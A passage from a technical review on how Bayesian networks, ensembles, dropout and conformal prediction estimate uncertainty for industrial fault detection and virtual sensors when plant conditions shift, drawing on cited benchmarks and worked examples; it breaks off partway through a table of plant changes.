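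### From test rigs to running plant

On the bearing, gear and hydraulic rigs, the researchers knew which fault was present and when. The forging data and the ammonia-plant record on which Ma and colleagues tested their diffusion sampler are closer to production, but neither tests whether a detector notices a new machine fault in service. Laboratory recordings also start with the fault already present, whereas damage in a plant grows gradually. The early stage, when a warning would be most valuable, is probably the hardest to distinguish from normal wear.

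*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) used ensembles to recognize unfamiliar data so that harmless anomalies would not count as faults. The method also dismissed some real faults, but diagnosis improved in every case study because it dismissed more harmless anomalies than faults. The paper notes that this balance depends on the data and could be reversed. A new kind of fault also produces unfamiliar data, so a plant that suppresses alarms on such data should keep the affected windows and have somebody review them.

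## Why a Bayesian network can be confident in unfamiliar conditions

Every method reported slightly less uncertainty for the three jet engines that wore out in an unfamiliar way than for the other engines, although their uncertainty should have been high. This conflicts with the usual reasoning that plausible networks agree near the training data and disagree away from it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this disagreement. It depends on assumptions the engineer makes before training starts, often without noticing.

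### Disagreement depends on the prior over functions

The simplest example has only two possible functions, g and h, which give different outputs for every input. Enough data from g rules out h, and the model is then certain that g is right for every input, even far outside the range of the data. In a plant, a model might assume that a pump follows one of two known performance curves. A week of readings at normal speed identifies the curve, and the model is then certain about every other speed too. If the pump departs from both curves at high speed, the model's uncertainty stays at zero, because it assumes that no other curve is possible.

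A neural network can represent many functions, but its prior does not make them all equally probable. Each random draw of weights produces one function, so the architecture and the prior over weights together determine a prior over functions. Training data then reduces the spread among these functions. The spread that remains at a new input depends on how strongly the prior links the output there to the outputs at the training inputs.

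Gaussian processes make this link explicit. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and the variance that remains at a new input x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

The first term is the prior variance. The sum over the training inputs x_i is the amount by which the data reduce that variance, and its coefficients β_i depend on x* and the training inputs.

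The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), depends only on the distance between two inputs relative to a length scale l. Far from all the training inputs, the kernel approaches zero, so the training data no longer reduce the variance, which returns to a prior value that is the same everywhere. An engineer would want an uncertainty detector to behave this way.

A very wide network with random Gaussian weights is also a Gaussian process, but its activation function determines the kernel. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without bias terms (the constants added to each unit's input), the kernel is proportional to

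‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The table shows how much of the prior variance remains after a single noise-free training example, for an input of length 1 and a length scale of 1.

| New input | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the training input | 22% | 0% |
| 2 times the training input | 63% | 0% |
| 3 times the training input | 98% | 0% |
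| Same length, at right angles to it | 86% | 90% |

The ReLU network is uncertain about an input in a new direction but not about a larger input in a familiar direction, such as a machine vibrating in its usual pattern at three times the amplitude. Bias terms weaken this effect. Noise in the training data leaves some uncertainty, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the output. This fits the earlier result that a Bayesian ReLU classifier's confidence levels off far from the data at a constant that may still be high.

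D'Angelo and Henning saw the difference in small tests where they could compute the posterior exactly. With two clusters of training points, the RBF kernel gave low uncertainty only around the clusters, while the ReLU kernel also gave low uncertainty in places without data. With two concentric rings, the ReLU networks did not give high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. The researchers also searched for the images on which a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits was least uncertain, and found images that barely looked like digits.

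The prior over weights also affects how confident the network is in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers fitted one network twice, once with a prior variance that shrank with the width of the layer and once with a fixed variance. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly. An engineer who tested them only on familiar data would have no reason to prefer either.

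### Why a more accurate posterior does not help

A BNN can fail to warn of unfamiliar conditions even without the rough approximations that most industrial studies use. The wide ReLU network had an exact posterior, and its uncertainty was still low in the wrong places. D'Angelo and Henning found much the same pattern in networks of ordinary width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but very slow form of Markov chain sampling. A better approximation gets closer to the posterior, so if the posterior itself has low uncertainty for an unfamiliar input, the approximation will too.

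They therefore object to the common practice of showing a new approximation's quality by how well it detects foreign inputs. This practice suggests that the true posterior would be the best detector of all, which nobody has established. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) make a shorter version of the argument in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* and ask researchers to take care when describing the safety capabilities of BNNs to practitioners. A vendor's statement that a monitor is Bayesian is not evidence that it will flag a new operating condition.

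Good prior knowledge can also weaken the warning that uncertainty gives in unfamiliar conditions. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a known repeating pattern, using either an RBF kernel or a kernel with the repetition built in. The repeating kernel roughly halved the squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range because it extended the pattern there. An engineer who builds a daily demand cycle or a mass balance into a virtual sensor faces the same trade-off. The estimates probably improve, but the sensor stays confident when the cycle breaks or a leak upsets the balance.

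The evidence comes from small problems, and the kernel explanation is exact only when the network predicts numerical values and the noise is Gaussian. The researchers found similar behaviour in a two-dimensional classification test, but without the same mathematical support.

### Inputs that never changed in training

A BNN can also fail in the opposite way, by reacting too strongly to something it has no data about. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes an input that was zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel that is always black. The network multiplies this input by a weight, but the product is always zero in training, so the weight doesn't affect the likelihood. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. When the input later becomes non-zero,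 each sampled network multiplies it by a different random weight and passes the result to the next layer.

Conventional training with a penalty on large weights instead pulls the unused weight to zero, so a later change in its input has no effect on the output.

A BNN can lose much more accuracy than a conventional network in unfamiliar conditions. Izmailov and colleagues cite their own earlier test, in which a BNN sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat a conventional network by more than 5 percentage points on clean photographs. On strongly pixelated versions of the same photographs, the BNN was 44% accurate and the conventional network 69%. To check the explanation, they added noise to handwritten digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The conventional network was very robust to this noise, but the BNN was not. The two networks did about equally well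 when the noise was added along the 50 directions with the most variation.

The result extends to any fixed linear relation among the training inputs, Σ c_j x_j = c_0. The corresponding combination of weights keeps its prior distribution, so the network again applies random weights to an input that breaks the relation.

### A controlled variable at its set point

Many inputs in industrial data hardly vary, because control loops are designed to keep them constant. The following example is an inference from the mathematics, since Izmailov and colleagues tested only images. Its numbers are invented.

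A virtual sensor estimates the concentration of a product in a heated tank. One of its inputs is the temperature, which the controller kept at 80 °C throughout training. The engineer had encoded this input as the deviation from 80 °C in units of 10 °C, so it was always zero in the training data. The prior gives this input's weight a standard deviation of 2 percentage points per unit. The sensor reports 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then the plant raises the temperature to 95 °C, and the true concentration falls to 56%.

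In a linear model, the deviation of 1.5 units adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points to each sampled estimate.

| | Estimate at 95 °C | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 60% | 3.2 points | 1.3 |
| Conventional model with a weight penalty | 60% | 1 point | 4 |

Both estimates are 4 points too high, but only the Bayesian model gives a warning. In a neural network, the random weights also pass through ReLUs, which usually shifts the average output, so the Bayesian estimate itself is likely to get worse. This estimate can therefore deteriorate even as disagreement among the sampled networks correctly signals that something has changed. The conventional network may keep giving a steady estimate without any warning.

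Which behaviour is better depends on whether the input matters. A corner pixel is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote, so a network should ignore it. Temperature is usually an input because an engineer expects it to affect the result, so ignoring it is an error that gives no warning. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) uses a very similar example, in which a model has two inputs and one stays constant in training. The training data cannot separate the effect of that input from the model's constant term, so many pairs of values for the two fit equally well until the input changes.

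Real temperatures fluctuate slightly around the set point, and a long record of these fluctuations can remove the Bayesian warning. Suppose the reading varies by 0.1 °C. With three laboratory samples a day for 100 days, the standard deviation of the weight only falls from 2 to 1.9, so the model still gives the warning. If a continuous analyser supplies a training value every minute over the same 100 days, there are 144,000 examples, and a model that treats them as independent reduces the standard deviation to 0.26. The extra uncertainty at 95 °C is then about 0.4 points instead of 3. If the fluctuations are only instrument noise, they have no relation to the concentration, and the model learns with high confidence that temperature makes no difference.

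### Redundant sensors

Two thermometers in the same tank have a fixed linear relation, because the difference between their readings stays close to zero while both work properly. If the estimate should rise by 1 point for each degree the tank warms, the training data determines that the two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide that total between them. The penalty on large weights favours an equal split, 0.5 each. If one thermometer then drifts upwards by 4 °C while the tank stays the same, the conventional estimate rises by 2 points without any warning. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, a linear Bayesian model's average estimate also rises by 2 points, but its standard deviation grows as if an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.8 points had been added.

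The approximation determines how much of this warning an engineer would get in practice. Mean-field inference can leave the weight of a constant-zero input at its prior, so it should react to the change of set point. But it cannot represent two weights that vary widely while their sum stays fixed, so it should react much less to the drifting thermometer. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both start from conventional training, and Izmailov and colleagues explain that they therefore share its insensitivity.

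Their accuracy figures for handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise fit this account. The BNN with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 43.2% accurate, compared with 62.5% for mean-field inference and 70.6% for the conventional network. But mean-field inference did best of the three when brightness changed, so sensitivity to unused directions is not the only factor.

### Dropout and ensembles that miss the change

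Many plants run at a few fixed production rates and seldom in between, which leaves gaps in the data. The curve-fitting test by Djupskås and colleagues had such a gap, with none of its 15, 50 or 150 training points in the middle of the range. The spreads of the BNN and a Gaussian process widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout spread stayed nearly constant and was sometimes even smaller there than near the training points.

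A two-dimensional version of the test had training points only outside a circle. The dropout network had large errors inside the circle, but its uncertainty was no higher there than outside. It had 10,000 training points, compared with 500 for the Gaussian process, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

The comparison is not entirely fair to dropout, because its networks used ReLUs while the BNN used a smooth activation function and the Gaussian process an RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning showed that these choices alone can change the uncertainty away from the data. But when Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random seeds, the uncertainty widened in the gap and at the ends. Separate training supplied some of the uncertainty that dropout alone had mostly failed to produce.

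This supports using an ensemble, but ensemble members can still extrapolate alike. If each member learns to give zero weight to temperature, which was constant in training, all of them return the same wrong estimate at 95 °C. Adding more members does not help, because training pushes that weight to zero in every member. Without the penalty on large weights, the unused weights would keep their random starting values, which differ between members, but these values are usually small, so the members' estimates may differ only slightly.

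### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A network turns its input into features before it classifies it, and training does not push it to learn features that do not help to separate the training classes. A new condition can then end up with the same features as a known one, which researchers call feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats largely overlapped, because training had not required the network to tell them apart. A score based on distance from the known classes in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

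A bearing classifier could fail in the same way. If it identifies inner-race damage by high energy in one frequency band, a loose coupling that raises energy in that band may produce nearly the same features. The classifier would then label the loose coupling as inner-race damage with high confidence, although the raw signals might look quite different to an engineer.

Uncertainty in the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. To measure this loss, Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have. The detector still could not fully separate the two. Even with the largest network tested, which had learned from images collected across the internet, the detector's AUROC fell more than 5% short of the maximum on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

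The last-layer Laplace approximation can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data increases. When Li and colleagues added training data to a three-class classifier that used this method, the posterior narrowed, and detection of foreign images declined until it approached that of a single conventional network. The method detects unfamiliar conditions only through its uncertainty about how to separate known faults, and more recordings of those faults reduce that uncertainty.

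### Priors that take the inputs into account

Both data-aware priors described here are set from the training inputs, but they have opposite effects. Izmailov and colleagues give the first layer's weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never varied, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay near zero. This improved the BNN's accuracy under most of the image changes they tried. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, for example, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. But in the heated tank, this prior would make the BNN ignore the temperature, as the conventional network does. That would protect its prediction from the unfamiliar temperature, but its uncertainty would no longer rise as a warning.

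Slavutsky and Blei aim to make the network more uncertain in unfamiliar conditions. Their prior depends on the new input as well as the training inputs, so a reading from the plant can change which weights count as plausible even before anyone knows the correct output. A second network receives a summary of the training data and the new input, and outputs a distribution over the weights of the last layer. To train it without data from the changed conditions, they draw many small random samples from the training set. Some of these samples differ from the full set by chance, and so imitate a change in conditions.

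When the middle of the input range was left out of training, the method gave high uncertainty there and low uncertainty at the edges, as it should. The tests on real data are less informative for a plant because about 10% of the training data came from the shifted group, so the new conditions were rare rather than absent. The main results also cover prediction error, not the detection of shifted inputs. The method keeps the feature layers fixed, which leaves it vulnerable to feature collapse.

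### Networks that preserve distance

Another approach is to choose an architecture that makes uncertainty rise away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine or radial basis units can have kernels close to the RBF kernel, and that their uncertainty then rises in this way in small problems. Deeper designs combine a Gaussian process at the output with limits on the earlier layers, so that inputs far apart stay far apart in feature space. Slavutsky and Blei compare two such designs, SNGP and DUE, with their own method. After both were trained on only half the range of a line, DUE gave too little uncertainty at the high end, while SNGP predicted poorly and gave too much.

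Those tests came from a paper proposing a competing method, and every method was tuned for prediction accuracy. A more basic difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. On handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning found that some foreign images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than genuine test digits were, so no length scale could accept the digits and reject all the foreign images. A virtual sensor with ten process variables is a more promising case if the engineer scales the variables sensibly. One degree may be a large change for a controlled temperature but a trivial one for the outside air.

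A model can also be accurate on inputs far from its training data. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of a classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes, which can still do well on extreme inputs, whereas one trained only on extremes may fail near the boundary. A pump monitor trained on borderline cases of cavitation would probably recognize severe cavitation, and a warning based on distance from the training data would then be unnecessary.

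### Ensembles trained to disagree

If the members of an ensemble extrapolate alike, repulsive training can make them differ by adding a term that penalizes similar weights or outputs. When the purpose is to approximate the posterior better, the objection about priors still applies, and D'Angelo and Henning list a repulsive method, which D'Angelo had helped develop, among those whose benchmarks may be misleading. When the penalty applies to outputs, someone has to choose the inputs at which the members should differ. Methods that specify the prior over functions directly have the same problem, because they can enforce that prior only on a chosen set of inputs.

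A related method, which trains a single network to be uncertain on examples of foreign data, has had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most other foreign images but not of handwritten digits, which looked quite unlike the examples. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. A plant that trained its monitor this way could get more warnings about new faults but worse diagnoses of known faults at a new speed.

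### Where Bayesian networks do help

The best evidence in favour of BNNs comes from small training sets. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and tested them on letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The entropy of a mean-field BNN detected these unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 91.8%, compared with 73.3% for a conventional network. A small training set leaves many networks plausible, and a detector can use the greater disagreement between them.

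The conventional network was a weak baseline, though. It was only 88.3% accurate on digits, compared with 95.2% for the BNN, and Raina and Schmah did not test an ensemble. On photographs, where both networks started from weights already trained on a much larger collection, the averages were 91.2% and 90.5%. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, reached only 68.7% there, which Raina and Schmah attribute to their choice of prior. Izmailov and colleagues found that a very small dataset can also harm a BNN's accuracy. With 50 training digits, their BNN was 53.4% accurate, compared with 66.4% for a conventional network with a weight penalty. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate.

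An engineer can look for misplaced confidence before it occurs in the plant. D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs for which the model's uncertainty is low and checking whether they resemble the training data. For a virtual sensor, the engineer could draw random combinations of readings within each instrument's range and keep those the detector would accept. If the accepted combinations include a tank at 95 °C, or readings 20 °C apart from two thermometers in the same tank, the detector is not sensitive to that variable, and the plant needs another way to check it.

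## How much reliability is lost when conditions change

Inspecting a model can show where its confidence is misplaced, but an engineer also needs to know how wrong its probabilities and intervals become when plant conditions change. Researchers measure this by training a model under one set of conditions and testing it under another. The losses in reliability are large, and in the main engineering test they depended more on the kind of change than on the uncertainty method.

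### The comparison that made ensembles the default

Before 2019, most tests of calibration used data that resembled the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertising records, then tested them on data that was less and less like the training data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. In the advertising records, they replaced category values at random with increasing probability.

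The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, across the altered test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Advertising, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
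| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | 25.4 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 16.2 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 14.1 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the data changed. Ensembles did best on most measures and datasets, which helps explain why they became the standard baseline. Their lead usually grew with the size of the change. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage did not come from size alone.

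The advertising results are a reason for caution because the data, a table of numbers and categories, resembles process data more than photographs do. The ensemble had the best Brier score for most degrees of change, but its calibration error was no lower than the ordinary network's. Under changed conditions, the last-layer methods did little better than an ordinary network, and sometimes worse. This is discouraging for the last-layer Laplace approximation, although Ovadia and colleagues did not test it. They also tested the methods on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, where even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the identifications made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

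Zamyatin and colleagues followed the same protocol in 2026, using the strongest distortions. Their ensemble of four still performed best, but its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. Calibration error rose from 0.7 to 20.6 points for the ensemble, from 2.1 to 25.1 for dropout, and from 3.4 to 32.3 for a single network. The error on clean data gave almost no indication of how large it would become under distortion.

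### Seven engineering datasets

Tests on artificially distorted photographs are a poor guide to how a virtual sensor will perform when conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested models that predict numbers, each at three degrees of a change that an engineer might face. With no shift, the training and test data came from the same conditions. Under a soft shift, the two overlapped, but the test data fell more towards one end of the range. Under a hard shift, the test conditions were absent from the training data, as in this table.

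| Quantity to predict | Training conditions | Test conditions under hard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear of a ship's gas-turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
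| Remaining life of simulated jet engines | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults |
| Carbon monoxide in a street | March to November | December to April |

The first five tests require extrapolation because their values lie outside the training range. The last two are conditional shifts, in which the sensor readings largely resemble those in the training data.

The twelve methods included a mean-field BNN, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, a Gaussian process, several tree-based models and four forms of conformal prediction. Each produced intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers tuned every method using only data from the training conditions, as a plant would have to do before a change. The table gives the average interval coverage across the seven datasets for some of the methods, and the average interval width as a percentage of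 the full range of true values.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always return an interval. The BNN's 95% intervals missed the true value nearly half the time. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, because the calibration errors came from the old conditions.

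Dropout's lead over the BNN and the ensemble does not justify choosing it. A statistical test on a score combining coverage and width found no consistent ranking of the methods under hard shift, although the test could detect only large differences with seven datasets. Dropout's intervals were also among the worst on the ammonia plant.

The highest coverage came from very wide intervals. With one choice of kernel, the Gaussian process covered every test value for the ship's turbine, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of true values. The split conformal method failed because its underlying model was a set of decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the training range. A similar tree model with conformal intervals predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for 25%, when the true average was 25.4. Calibration under the old conditions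 could not correct the interval's position. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

The soft-shift averages also hide failures in some subgroups. The ensemble covered 91% of test values overall and the BNN 90%, but each covered only 81% in its worst subgroup. In the concrete, yacht and ship turbine data, the subgroups were ranges of the variable that had shifted, so the worst was usually the one furthest from the training conditions.

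### Engines with an unseen fault, and a sensor in winter

Coverage under hard shift averaged 46% on the five extrapolation tests and 81% on the two conditional shifts. For the jet engines with an unseen fan fault, coverage ranged from 53% to 99% depending on the method. Training and test engines flew under the same operating conditions, so their sensor readings overlapped widely.

The best of these results look better than they are. Split conformal prediction covered 94% of the test values for the engines with the new fault, but even without a shift, its intervals spanned about two-thirds of the scale. Lawal and colleagues capped remaining life at 125 flights, so the intervals were roughly 80 flights wide, too wide to plan an overhaul. The test group also included compressor faults, which were in the training data, so the 94% does not measure coverage on the new fault alone.

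*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports 93.5% to 95.2% coverage for 95% intervals on the standard versions of the simulated engine data. These figures measure performance on the kinds of engine the model trained on, so a maintenance planner should not apply them to a new fault.

Lawal and colleagues also used the engine data to test calibrating split conformal prediction on randomly chosen rows instead of whole engines. Coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% even without any shift, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals also became about a quarter narrower, so the faulty procedure made the results look more precise.

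The street sensor is the only one of the seven datasets that records a real deployment over time. The model estimated carbon monoxide from a low-cost sensor and was calibrated against a certified analyser until the end of November. At most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the training range on any one input, but coverage over the whole deployment was only 71% to 92%, depending on the method. In a separate run, the ensemble's monthly coverage was 77% to 84% from December to March, compared with at least 93% on unused data from before December. Coverage dropped within the first weeks and stayed low, so the good autumn results did not predict the decline.

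Intervals can stay reliable when the model has been adapted to the new conditions. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used domain adaptation, which usually aligns the features of old, labelled data with those of new, unlabelled data. Its 95% intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the true values in three test scenarios. This is encouraging for planned changes that a plant can record in advance, but less so for unexpected faults.

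### Why the ensemble's intervals were too narrow

Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets (1 would mean a perfect match in order). But the intervals did not widen enough. On average they reached about 20% of the full range on either side of the estimate, while the root-mean-square error was 36%.

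A likely reason is that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. If network k predicts μ_k, the average prediction is μ̄ and the true value is y, then

average of (μ_k − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + variance of the μ_k

The monitor can compute only the last term. The first term on the right is the error the networks share, and calculating it requires the true value.

Suppose five networks estimate the flow through a pump running faster than at any point in their training data. The numbers are invented, and the intervals leave out predicted noise.

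| Speed above the training range | Estimates | Average | 95% interval | True flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 | 103 | 100.2 to 105.8 | 107 |
| 20% | 102, 105, 108, 111, 114 | 108 | 99.7 to 116.3 | 120 |

The networks' predictions differ three times as much at the higher speed, and the error is also three times as large, so the uncertainty correctly ranks the two conditions by error. But both intervals miss the true flow. Intervals 1.5 times as wide would contain it, but the engineer can find that factor only by measuring the flow at the new speeds. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted under the old conditions would work.

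An ensemble's uncertainty may therefore be more useful for deciding which estimates to check first than as a literal error margin. But the correlation compares only test values within the changed conditions, so it doesn't show how many of them would have crossed an alarm threshold set during normal operation.

### Why tuning on old data did not help

Each method had settings to choose, such as network size, dropout rate or the standard deviation of the BNN's prior. Lawal and colleagues compared each tuned model with its default version on validation data from the training conditions and then on the test data, using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses. The correlation between improvement on the validation data and improvement on the test data was 0.33 with no shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, tuning helped no more often than chance,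 with tuned models beating the defaults in 49% of cases, compared with 58% under soft shift and 59% with no shift.

Settings that do equally well on familiar data can behave differently on unfamiliar data, as D'Angelo and Henning's two priors did. Tuning could have large, unpredictable effects. For the conformal Gaussian process, choosing the kernel on the old data raised coverage from 25% to 72% for the building with more glazing but lowered it from 100% to 54% for the ship's turbine.

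Engineers who expect a plant to run outside its past range can learn more by leaving the most extreme recorded conditions out of training and testing the monitor on them. If a pump has run at up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, they can train the monitor on speeds up to 2,500 and test it on the higher speeds. This measures how well the monitor extrapolates from 2,500 to 3,000, but the results may differ above 3,000.

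### A conformal method that can decline to give an interval

The twelfth method, weighted conformalized quantile regression, could abstain. Ordinary split conformal prediction weights all calibration errors equally, while the weighted version gives more weight to errors on inputs that have become more common in the new conditions. To find the weights, the software trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and estimates how much more common each input has become. The new reading also gets its own weight.

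For a 95% interval, the software looks for an error large enough that errors up to that size carry at least 95% of the total weight. If the new reading alone carries more than 5%, no finite error is large enough, and the software returns an infinite interval. With 99 calibration errors of weight 1 each, this happens once the new reading's weight exceeds about 5.2.

Uneven weights cause abstention as well, because they leave few calibration samples that matter. The effective sample size is

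(Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

where w_j is the weight of calibration sample j. If 10 of 100 samples have weight 10 and the other 90 have weight 0.1, the effective sample size is about 12. In the soft-shift test on buildings, where it was also 12, the method abstained on 54% of test values. With an effective size above 120, it abstained on at most 1%. Using the exact weights instead of estimated ones did not help, so the shortage of relevant samples was the main cause.

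Under hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 85% of test values, and on 98% in the extrapolation tests. Abstaining was right because the old errors contained no information about the new range. The few intervals it returned were not always reliable. For old concrete, it returned intervals for only 3% of test values, and 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

The method abstained much less under the two conditional shifts, on 37% of test values for the engines and 68% for the street sensor. The remaining intervals had coverage of 97% and 95%, but those figures are not guaranteed, because reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a changed relation between input and answer. A sensor that drifts while its readings stay in the usual range could leave the weights almost unchanged. The method also needs a batch of readings from the new conditions to compute the weights,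 so it would be of little use in the first minutes after a sudden change.

### Recalibration and ensembling in classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether temperature scaling, a common calibration correction, still works after conditions change. The study used satellite images with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise, but fitted the correction on clean images only. Under moderately severe cloud, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a calibration error of 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after it. The ranking of the 16 networks by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under that cloud.

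Abstaining on the least confident 10% of classifications improved accuracy less and less as the distortion grew, until the gain disappeared. This was partly because accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%, so even a perfect choice of which 10% to refuse would have raised it only to 16.7%. But the ranking of classifications by confidence also got worse. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures how far the ranking falls short of the best possible one, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderately severe cloud.

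Ensembles removed only part of the calibration error, and under the heaviest cloud they made at least one network's calibration worse. But these ensembles had a built-in weakness. Their five members were separate last layers on the same fixed features, so if the cloud destroyed the useful features, it did so for every member.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, obtained better results from ensembles of three complete networks, often with different designs. They used eight image tasks with real changes, including new medical scanners and new tissue-staining methods. Ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members under these changes, whichever correction the researchers applied. The contrast with the satellite study fits the bearing results, where the mixed ensemble did better than the plain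 one, but the two studies also used different tasks.

Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under changed conditions, while scaling the averaged output often gave better calibration on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set helped single networks under changed conditions but often harmed ensembles. Improvements under changed conditions often made calibration on familiar data worse. A plant that tests corrections only on normal operation could therefore reject the one that would work better after a change.

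### Six changes to test for in a plant

These results apply to a plant only if the engineer can identify which kind of change is happening. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) distinguishes sensor drift caused by ageing from drift caused by surrounding conditions such as temperature. A model that receives the temperature could learn to correct for the second kind within the range it trained on. The street model received temperature and humidity and still lost coverage in winter, though its data cannot separate the effect of the season from that of the ageing sensor. The 2025 paper calls calibrating the instrument the only real cure for drift, because software corrections just reduce how often calibration is needed.

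A replacement sensor may have a different offset or sensitivity, so the same reading corresponds to a different true value. The new medical scanners are the closest comparison, but a change in image quality may be easier to detect than a small offset in one pressure reading.

A new load range is a covariate shift if it changes only the inputs, but its effect on vibration data is often more complicated. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) notes that speed and load affect vibration very differently, and that a change of speed can obscure the pattern of a fault. An engineer should therefore test the two separately. According to *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a fault can also alter the machine's operating conditions. Software that removes every trace of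 load from the signal may therefore remove evidence of the fault too. *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions* (2025) describes a correction for speed and load that requires new conditions to lie within the training range and away from resonance.

The kind of shift that a feedstock change causes depends on what the plant measures. If a plant measures its ore's moisture and the moisture rises, the model receives an unusual input. If the ore's mineral content changes and no instrument measures it, the inputs may look normal while the correct answer changes. Zong and colleagues list feedstock changes, maintenance, changes of control policy and sensor drift as reasons a validated virtual sensor goes wrong.

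The table applies the evidence to six common changes. The third column shows how a good uncertainty estimate should respond if it uses only the monitor's inputs.

| Change | Kind of shift | Should uncertainty rise? | Test that would show it | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Conditional | Not for slow drift in one channel, unless it breaks a relation with other sensors | Add slow drift to recorded data and count the flags | Coverage loss measured on a street sensor, with winter as a second cause; lack of warning inferred |
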